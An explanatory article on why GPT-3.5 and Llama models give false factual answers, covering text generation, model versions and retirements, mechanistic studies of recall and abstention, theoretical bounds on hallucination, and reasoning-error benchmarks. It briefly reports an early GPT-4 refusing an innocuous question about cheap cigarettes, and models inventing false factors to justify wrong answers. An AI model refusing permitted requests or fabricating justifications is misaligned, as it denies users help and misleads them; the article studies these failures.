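# How reliable are factual claims from GPT-3.5 and Llama models? Fabricated answers, reasoning errors and how tools should disclose them

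## The models and the three kinds of answer they give

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. GPT-3.5 and Llama are two families of these models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT when the chatbot opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Outside developers can download Meta's Llama models and build on them. A very large number of people have since seen text generated by chatbots, summarising tools and writing aids based on one family or the other.

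GPT-3.5 and Llama models have invented court cases and book titles, misstated dates and drawn wrong conclusions, often in the same confident tone as their correct answers. *Hallucination* is the common name for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Versions differ in size, age and training, so a tool's reliability depends partly on which one it runs, but all of them can make errors because of the way they produce text.

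### How a model produces text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. A 200-word answer takes about 270 rounds. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* similarly describes Llama as a system that repeatedly predicts the next word.

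The software can pick the most probable token every time, or it can *sample*, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. If s(i) is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose the text so far ends with "His name is Elvis", and the scores are 2 for Presley, 1 for Perkins and 0 for Costello (invented numbers, with all other tokens left out). At a temperature of 1 the three names have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 Presley rises to 87 per cent. At 2 it falls to 51 and Perkins climbs to 31. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software usually treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to take the top token every time.

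Lowering the temperature makes output more repeatable, but it improves accuracy only where the model's leading candidate was already right. If a text is about the singer Elvis Perkins and the model ranks another surname first, a low temperature makes the wrong name almost certain. Readers of a finished tool often cannot tell which setting produced their answer because, as Meta notes of Llama, developers decide whether to expose the control.

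Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens that came next in the training text receive high probabilities. Neither training nor text generation checks whether a statement is true. Many true sentences get high probabilities because people write a lot of them, but so do false sentences that people repeat often. A developer can add an outside check, for instance by fetching documents and placing them in the prompt, but the model still answers from those documents by predicting the next token.

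### Base models and chat models

A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because exam papers and web forums contain both. Developers train it further to follow instructions and converse, which produces a *chat model*. For Llama 3, Meta (2024) used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts it toward responses people prefer. The names usually show the difference. "Meta-Llama-3.1-8B" is a base model, and "Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct" is the chat model made from it.

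The second stage seems to add little knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4, the successor of GPT-3.5, before and after this stage, and both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. On TruthfulQA, which pairs its questions with statistically appealing wrong answers, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the further training improved its results greatly. The second stage may therefore change which of the available answers the model gives more than it changes what the model has stored. The comparison covers only GPT-4, so it is indirect evidence about GPT-3.5 and Llama.

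A model's stored knowledge also ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. Meta gives a cutoff of March 2023 for the smaller Llama 3 model and December 2023 for the larger one, although it released both on the same day in April 2024. The larger model's training text could therefore include an event from summer 2023 that is missing from the smaller model's.

### GPT-3.5 and its retirement

The name GPT-3.5 covers several models, and OpenAI has not published their sizes. Developers reached them through an API, a connection that sends a prompt to OpenAI's computers and returns the generated text. The chat version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, arrived there on 1 March 2023, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks the lifespans of software. OpenAI then issued a series of fixed snapshots, and the four digits at the end of a snapshot's name give the month and day. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's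 running list of retirements, set these dates:

| Version | Scheduled shutdown | Replacement OpenAI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 28 September 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 28 September 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |
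| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-terra |

The name "gpt-3.5-turbo" was an alias that pointed to earlier snapshots in 2023 and to the 0125 snapshot in its last years. Readers therefore need a date to tell which model was tested when a study reports an error rate for "GPT-3.5" or "ChatGPT". The difference can matter. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its GPT-3.5 models had been improving with continued iteration, and it plotted three of them separately in its own tests of factual accuracy.

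GPT-3.5 is now almost entirely retired. Its support ended on 23 October 2026, according to endoflife.date, and versions that customers had fine-tuned on their own data had the same shutdown date. By 18 November, GPT-3.5 was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models separately through its cloud, retired the 0301 and 0613 snapshots on 13 February 2025, and by June 2026 its schedule of current models did not list GPT-3.5. A few private installations may survive, since OpenAI sometimes provides dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. OpenAI's newest general models in late November 2026 were GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

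### Llama and open weights

Meta released the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and made the series available to businesses with Llama 2. The dates and sizes below come from Meta's *Llama Models* and, for the last two rows, from a copy of Meta's project page at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. "B" stands for billions of parameters. Context length is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, which limits the length of the documents a tool can supply.

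| Version | Launch | Sizes | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 4,000 |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8B, 70B | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 128,000 |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1B, 3B; with image input 11B, 90B | 128,000 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4 December 2024 | 70B | 128,000 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Scout and Maverick, each with 17B in use per token | 10 million, 1 million |

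Meta released all of these with *open weights*, meaning that anyone could download the models for free, run them on their own equipment, and modify or fine-tune them (Fortune, 2026). A small firm could put a Llama model inside a product without sending its customers' questions to Meta. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) sets terms for use, reproduction, distribution and modification. Because developers can modify the models, a tool "built on Llama" may run one that behaves differently from the one Meta released, and an error rate measured on the original may not apply to it.

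Llama 3.3 does not fit Meta's description of its models as open source, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Users must sign a licence that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognise, and Meta has not disclosed the training data. Although outsiders can test a Llama model's output as often as they like, they cannot check whether a given fact was in its training data.

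The Llama models remain available, though some older versions are being withdrawn. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model and the first of a new family, but a spokesperson told VentureBeat that "our current Llama models will continue to be available". In September Meta's developer site still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models. Meta has replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B in its download process, and Microsoft set 13 June 2026 as the retirement date for several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, while continuing to offer Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

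Guinness (2026), in *Muse Wonder, Muse Spark, and Muse Ember*, a guide for the software company Zapier, writes that the Llama models can still be downloaded but are out of date. Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, now runs on Muse Spark. Guinness also writes that Meta used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to inflate its benchmark scores, which is a reason to check whether any published figure came from the model that users received.

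Meta's newer open models include Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, and a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, which Meta announced on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The larger model needs two high-end desktop computers, whereas the smallest Llamas can run on a phone. Developers can still use the older models. A downloaded copy of Llama 2 has no shutdown date, and for as long as someone runs it, its answers will come from training text older than its July 2023 release.

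### Two standards for a false statement

Researchers call a statement a *closed-domain* error if the text the user supplied doesn't support it, and an *open-domain* error if it is false about the world. A grader (the person, program or second model that judges the answer) can check summaries, translations and answers from a company handbook against the supplied text. When a user asks a question about history or medicine without supplying a text, the grader must find the truth elsewhere.

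An answer can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that misprints the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening year as 1923 instead of 1932. A summary that repeats 1923 is faithful to the article but false. If the summary gives 1932, it is true, but a strict closed-domain test would count it as an error because the article does not support that date. A tool that answers from fetched documents can therefore score very well for faithfulness while repeating the documents' mistakes.

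A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or recalls it wrongly, or because it reasons incorrectly from facts it has. Either failure can occur with or without a supplied text.

Critics object to the word "hallucination" because it implies that software has a mind that perceives things. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

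### Correct, wrong and abstaining answers

OpenAI printed a TruthfulQA question that shows how an answer can go wrong. It describes an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis, and asks for the surname. Elvis Presley's father was not an actor, so the right answer is Perkins. A model can respond in three ways:

| Response | Class |
|---|---|
| "His name is Elvis Perkins." | Correct |
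| "His name is Elvis Presley." | Wrong |
| "I don't know which Elvis this is." | Abstention |

GPT-4 answered Presley. The test offered four options, one with the name Perkins and three with the name Presley, and no way to abstain. A model with no information about the singer therefore has to guess.

When models can say they don't know, the number of correct answers doesn't show how often they are wrong. For example, two models might each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gets the other 40 wrong, while the second gets 10 wrong and says it doesn't know the answer to 30, the first gives users four times as many false answers.

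Graders still have to decide how to classify some responses. "Probably Presley" is hedged, but it names an incorrect answer, so it counts as wrong. A long response can contain a dozen claims, some true and some false, so graders classify each claim separately. Models also abstain for reasons other than missing knowledge. OpenAI found that training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it refuse innocuous ones, and an early version of GPT-4 declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

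## How a model recalls a fact and when it invents one

Training leaves traces of facts across the billions of weights in GPT-3.5 and Llama models, not in a table where the models can look them up. The models answer a factual question with the same calculation they use to continue a poem. Researchers have followed parts of this calculation by changing its intermediate values and seeing how the answer changed. This requires a model's weights, which outsiders never had for GPT-3.5, so the evidence comes from Llama, Google's Gemma models and Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude.

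### From a name to an answer

When a model processes the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and components called multilayer perceptrons update each list separately.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how two Gemma 2 models recall facts and found much the same steps earlier researchers had found elsewhere. Early attention heads gather the parts of the name onto its last token, here "Jordan". The perceptrons in the early layers add associated information to that token's list of numbers. Later attention heads pick out the attribute needed to answer the question and carry it to the end of the text, where it gives "Basketball" the highest score for the next token.

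*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) measured how much two of these steps matter. Just before the later attention heads acted, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average when tokens were scored from the name's list, and the heads moved it to first place. When the researchers replaced the name's list with an earlier layer's version, which lacked the added information, the rate of successful extraction fell by up to 50 per cent.

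Any of the steps can fail. Yu and colleagues (2024), cited by Ferrando and colleagues, attribute false answers to the model either having little information to attach to a name or attaching the right information and then extracting the wrong piece of it. In both cases the model still has to write something. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a chat, and it continued with pickleball. Sentences that begin this way nearly always name a sport next, so the model scores sports highly even when it has no information about the person.

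### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

When asked about Batkin in a chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku instead apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of him. Chat training had taught the model to abstain, and two groups of researchers have looked for what triggers this behaviour.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into simpler components. One component was active almost exclusively on known names and another almost exclusively on unknown ones. The unknown-name component was also active on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

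When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name component in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name component, the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. Across the 100 questions, however, this change reduced refusals only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B contains similar components, with weaker effects. Because the researchers found the components in the base model, chat training probably taught the model to decline questions using a signal that already existed.

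Lindsey and colleagues found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default in a chat, and a familiar name activates other components that suppress them. The model can therefore invent an answer when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-name components were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

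If other models work the same way, an obscure question about a famous person is riskier than it looks, because the familiar name makes the model less likely to decline to answer than an unknown name would. The evidence so far comes from a handful of worked cases. The researchers' method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to change the components far beyond their usual strength to see an effect. Strengthening the unknown-name components was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

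### Why rare facts fail most

How much a model recalls about a subject depends heavily on how often the subject appears in its training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer questions more accurately when their training text contains more documents relevant to the answer. Other researchers found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared many times in training.

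Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested this on academic references. He asked GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model than GPT-3.5, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, without web access. Of the 100 records it produced, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Outsiders cannot count how often a paper appeared in the training text, so Niimi used its citation count instead.

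The more citations a paper had, the more closely GPT-4.1 reproduced its record. Near-verbatim copies appeared only above roughly 1,000 citations. The extended study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), reports that the least-cited paper copied this closely had 1,248 citations, and that the midpoint of the change was at about 90 citations. But GPT-4.1 still gave the wrong year and venue for the original paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations. The figure of 1,000 comes from a small sample in one field and from one model, so it may not apply to GPT-3.5 or Llama.

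A model needs more repetition to recall some parts of a reference than others. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right even for papers with fairly few citations, but it rarely got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000. Its accuracy on the year of publication was almost unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that people mention titles and first authors in many places, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists. For the year, Niimi suggests that the model fills in one typical of the topic. A correct title and first author are therefore weak evidence that the rest of a reference is correct.

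A model can also get common facts wrong when they resemble one another. For one record, GPT-4.1 gave the author list of a well-known paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images, but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Several real papers have similar titles, and the model appears to have blended them.

The prompt may have made the problem worse. It allowed the model to leave a field blank if unsure, but it also required structured output with no explanation, which Niimi argues effectively ruled out "I don't know".

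### The bound from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that successful training leads a model to make some false statements, even if the training text contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from a rule or pattern, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

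Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source would give birthdays missing from the text. A base model that imitates the source well will therefore give birthdays missing from the text in about 20 per cent of its own birthday statements. It has no way to tell each person's right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

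The proof uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many facts are missing. It does not imply that the model gets the once-seen facts wrong, since the model could have memorised them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

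error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The error rate is the share of all responses that are false when questions are asked as often as they appear in training. N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the examples answer exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates above a certain threshold and their total probability in the training text.

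For birthdays, E is 364. Suppose s is 20 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration. The error rate must then be at least 17.9 per cent with a billion training examples and at least 14.3 per cent with ten million. With 10,000, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound doesn't constrain the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also give a short version, in which 20 per cent of facts seen once means at least 20 per cent hallucinations, but it leaves out the smaller terms.

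The proof assumes that:

- the training text contains only correct answers and abstentions;
- each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions;
- there is only one way to write each answer.

Real text breaks all three assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text and multiple wordings of the same fact to raise the error rate further, but patterns that link one fact to another could lower it. They also argue that δ is normally small in a base model, because a simple adjustment would help a model with a large δ predict its training text better, and training tends to make such adjustments.

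### Objections to the bound

Kalai and colleagues say that their bound does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem. Chat training can move a model in the same direction, although tests that give no credit for abstaining reward guessing.

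The bound also does not explain why models invent publications, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that publications tend to appear several times in training text, in other papers' reference lists and on authors' web pages, so statistics alone do not force a model to invent them. They suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. Niimi's results fit this suggestion better than they fit the bound, because GPT-4.1 made mistakes about papers with hundreds or thousands of citations, whose details probably appeared many times in its training text.

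Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text can produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

They also asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Within the same framework, they proved that hallucination depends on "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model with no innovation cannot hallucinate, but a model with some innovation very probably will, even if its training text is larger. The proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it has little bearing on answers that a model can derive from a rule.

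Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the original bound experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, in which each item depends only on the one before it, on lists of facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements among those generated rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The direction matches the theory, but the exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that the researchers did not try to turn the bound into a formula for predicting error rates. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication, so the test was not fully independent.

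### Fine-tuning on new facts

A business that adapts a Llama model may want to teach it new facts, such as details of the firm's products. In a study of fine-tuning on new information by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), hallucination rates fell at first and later rose, according to Kalai and colleagues. Kang and colleagues (2024), whom Miao and Kearns cite, also linked unfamiliar fine-tuning examples to more hallucination. One possible reason is that such examples train a model to give a definite answer when it has no stored knowledge to support one. The studies of known-name signals did not test this explanation.

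Miao and Kearns studied how repetition in training data affects hallucination. They generated 10,000 fictitious biographies, each with a name, a birth date, an employer and four other details, and fine-tuned four small models on samples of them. The models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. Ordinary training steadily improved a model's answers to direct questions about the people, but the model still made false statements at a high rate when it wrote biographies freely. Testing a model only with direct questions could miss these errors.

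The researchers then deliberately repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of training. This cut hallucinations by about 40 per cent in T5-Small, a model with a different design from GPT-3.5 and Llama, but accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. In two versions of GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-3.5, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucinations by 8 to 10 per cent, while repetition at the end increased them. Developers who fine-tune Llama, which shares GPT-2's basic design, therefore have little reason to expect a 40 per cent reduction.

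### Contradicting a fact and inventing one

A *factual hallucination* is a false statement about the world caused by missing or wrongly recalled knowledge. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides these errors into contradictions of established facts and fabrications. Its example of a contradiction is an answer that lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language models. TF-IDF exists, but it is a formula for weighting words, as any textbook on the subject would show.

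A *fabricated answer* describes something that does not exist. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of customer analysis, it gave a nonexistent one titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers. The journal is real, two of the surnames belong to researchers who have published together, and the title begins like a real article's. Llama models make the same kind of error. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and it gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and the year 2007. The real dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001.

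Models can also fabricate claims about real people and things. Xu and colleagues count invented quotations and unverified claims about real people as fabrication, and reliable sources may neither confirm nor refute them. A reader who cannot find the source of such a quotation cannot easily tell whether the quotation is invented or the source is hard to find.

Some errors fall between the two kinds. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for journal articles on 25 computer-science topics where most leading work appears at conferences. With little or no reasoning before the answer, 66 to 75 per cent of the records were conference papers or preprints, which broke the instruction but mostly existed as described. With more reasoning, that share fell to between 13 and 26 per cent, but 11 to 13 per cent of the records assigned a real paper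 to a journal that had not published it, and another 11 to 12 per cent described papers that do not exist. A quick title search would expose most of the invented papers, but the misattributed ones would appear in the results and look correct.

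## How a line of reasoning goes wrong

A *reasoning hallucination* is a false step or conclusion that a model reaches even though it had the facts it needed, such as a total that leaves out a number the user supplied. One such error can lead to others, because the model predicts each new token from the text so far, including its own mistakes.

### Why an early error carries forward

Users and developers often ask a model to write out its working before it answers. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, usually helps. The model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a problem with ten successive operations may be too much for a one-word reply. If the model writes down each result, it can use that result in the next operation.

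A mistake in one step of a line of reasoning carries into the steps that follow. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on school maths problems, such as the price of a hotel phone call. The call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 a minute after that and $0.30 a minute after the 25th. Bills above $10 get a 25 per cent discount. A 60-minute call costs $6 plus $7.50 plus $10.50, or $24, and the discount reduces this to $18. Suppose a model applies the middle rate to 25 minutes instead of 15. It gets $12.50 for that part, then $29 for the total and $21.75 for the bill. The last two calculations are done correctly but use a wrong number, so a reader who checks only those will find no error.

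If each step in a line of reasoning has probability r of being right, and no step affects another, the chance that all n steps are right is rⁿ. With ten steps at 95 per cent each, that chance is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), so roughly four answers in ten contain at least one mistake. The share of ten-step answers without mistakes rises to 90 per cent if each step is 99 per cent likely to be right, and falls to 35 per cent if each is 90 per cent likely to be right.

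Real steps are not independent. Some questions are harder than others, so errors cluster in the hard ones. If a model gets every step right on half its questions and 90 per cent of steps right on the other half, its average is still 95 per cent, but about 67 per cent of its ten-step answers contain no mistakes. One error can also cause another, as in the phone bill. A model sometimes corrects an earlier mistake, so a flawed chain can still end in the right answer. Such corrections may be uncommon. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites an analysis in which models rarely changed their answers after re-checking them.

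Mirzadeh and colleagues tested how a problem's length affects accuracy by removing a clause from their problems or adding one or two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o is a later OpenAI model than GPT-3.5. The 2024 model o1-preview is an early *reasoning model*, a model trained to write long working before it answers.

| Length of the problem | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
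|---|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | 79.5 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| Standard | 74.6 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| One clause added | 53.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Two clauses added | 28.3 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

From row to row, Llama's score lost 6 per cent of its value, then 28 per cent, then 47 per cent. A constant error rate per step would have shrunk it by about the same proportion each time. Longer problems apparently added steps and also made each step less reliable, although a new clause does not always add exactly one step. Mirzadeh and colleagues list most of these Llama figures for both the base and the chat model, but they probably belong to the chat model, whose score on the original problems was much closer to them.

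### False answers that snowball

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed how one wrong word at the start of an answer can lead to false statements after it. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo, and to GPT-4, with the software always taking the top token. There were three sets of 500 questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (always yes);
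- whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college (always no);
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities (always no).

These yes-or-no questions take several steps to work out, but the models nearly always answered before writing any working. ChatGPT's first token was "Yes" or "No" 98.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4's was 95.7 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result which implies that models of this type cannot solve large enough prime-number and flight problems within a single token, if standard conjectures in computer science hold.

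Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, it went on to justify it. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. Yet when the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, the models often rejected them. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: mistakes recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: mistakes recognised |
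|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

The "wrong" columns show shares of all 500 questions, and the "recognised" columns show shares of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT recognised 68.6 per cent of its senator mistakes, but their count of 98 out of 153 is 64.1 per cent. The table uses the corrected figure, which lowers ChatGPT's average from 67 to 66 per cent.

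Zhang and colleagues call this pattern *snowballing*. They argue that training favours continuations that fit the text so far, and that after an opening "No" an invented factor fits better than a statement that the number is prime. Missing ability explains some of the errors just as well. ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors even when the researchers asked about them separately, so it may have been bad at division. A general tendency to answer "no" could also explain both the wrong answers and the later corrections on the prime numbers, but not on the senators and flights, where the wrong answer was "yes".

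The error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions they expected the models to fail. Every question in a set also had the same correct answer, so a model that tended toward the wrong answer could fail nearly the whole set. GPT-4 did worse than the older ChatGPT on all three sets.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut ChatGPT's average error rate from 60 to 9 per cent and GPT-4's from 83 to 4 per cent. Both models then got all 500 senator questions right. Raising the temperature hardly changed the results. Some snowballing remained even when the models showed their working. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when only two did, and then chose the nonexistent one for its route. It recognised 123 of its 139 remaining flight mistakes when the researchers asked about them separately. A tool that makes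 a model give its verdict before its explanation therefore risks errors that the same model could avoid.

### Scores on school mathematics

GSM8K was for several years a standard test of step-by-step reasoning. It contains more than 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The scores below come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and two Meta reports, *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

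| Model | Correct | Tested by | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | OpenAI, 2023 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 56.8% | Meta, July 2023 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | Meta, July 2024 | 8, with step-by-step working |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat model | 84.5% | Meta, July 2024 | 8, with step-by-step working |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chat model | 96.8% | Meta, July 2024 | 8, with step-by-step working |

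In 2023, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model each got more than four in ten of these problems wrong. A year later, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did far better than the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The two GPT-3.5 figures differ by 24 points, but the model version and the prompt both changed, so the gap cannot be attributed to either change alone.

Training on similar problems can also raise a score. When Meta added GSM8K's training problems to the last stage of training an 8B model, its score on held-out problems improved by 24 per cent, while the 405B model's score barely changed. Meta wrote that it left such training sets out of this stage when training the models it released. OpenAI included some of GSM8K's training problems in GPT-4's training text and reported a score of 92 per cent.

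Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised GSM8K questions by turning 100 of them into templates and generating 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, but Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o scored about the same on both. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the differences are not statistically significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but do not share those assumptions.

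### Irrelevant details

The researchers saw a larger effect with GSM-NoOp, a version in which they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

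| Model | Correct on the new versions | Correct with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Llama 3 8B scored about the same when the prompt contained eight worked problems whose solutions each ignored an irrelevant clause. Some other models improved a lot when they saw eight solved versions of the same question. The researchers did not test GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

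Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match problems to patterns from their training instead of reasoning formally. The scores fit that account but do not prove it. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so using every number often works. Some of the added clauses could also mislead a person. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview and o1-mini both left the donated items out of the comparison. The kiwi problem has no such ambiguity. The result matters for tools that summarise or calculate from real documents, which are full of numbers irrelevant to the question.

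### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, on 30 facts about invented people, each worded in 30 ways. Each sentence gave a description and then a name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name.

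The researchers also trained the model on 30 facts that put the name before the description. When given the name, the model produced the description half the time, but when given the description, it never produced the right name. It assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. A first-generation Llama model with 7 billion parameters failed in the same way, and neither extra wordings of the facts nor a much larger set of facts helped.

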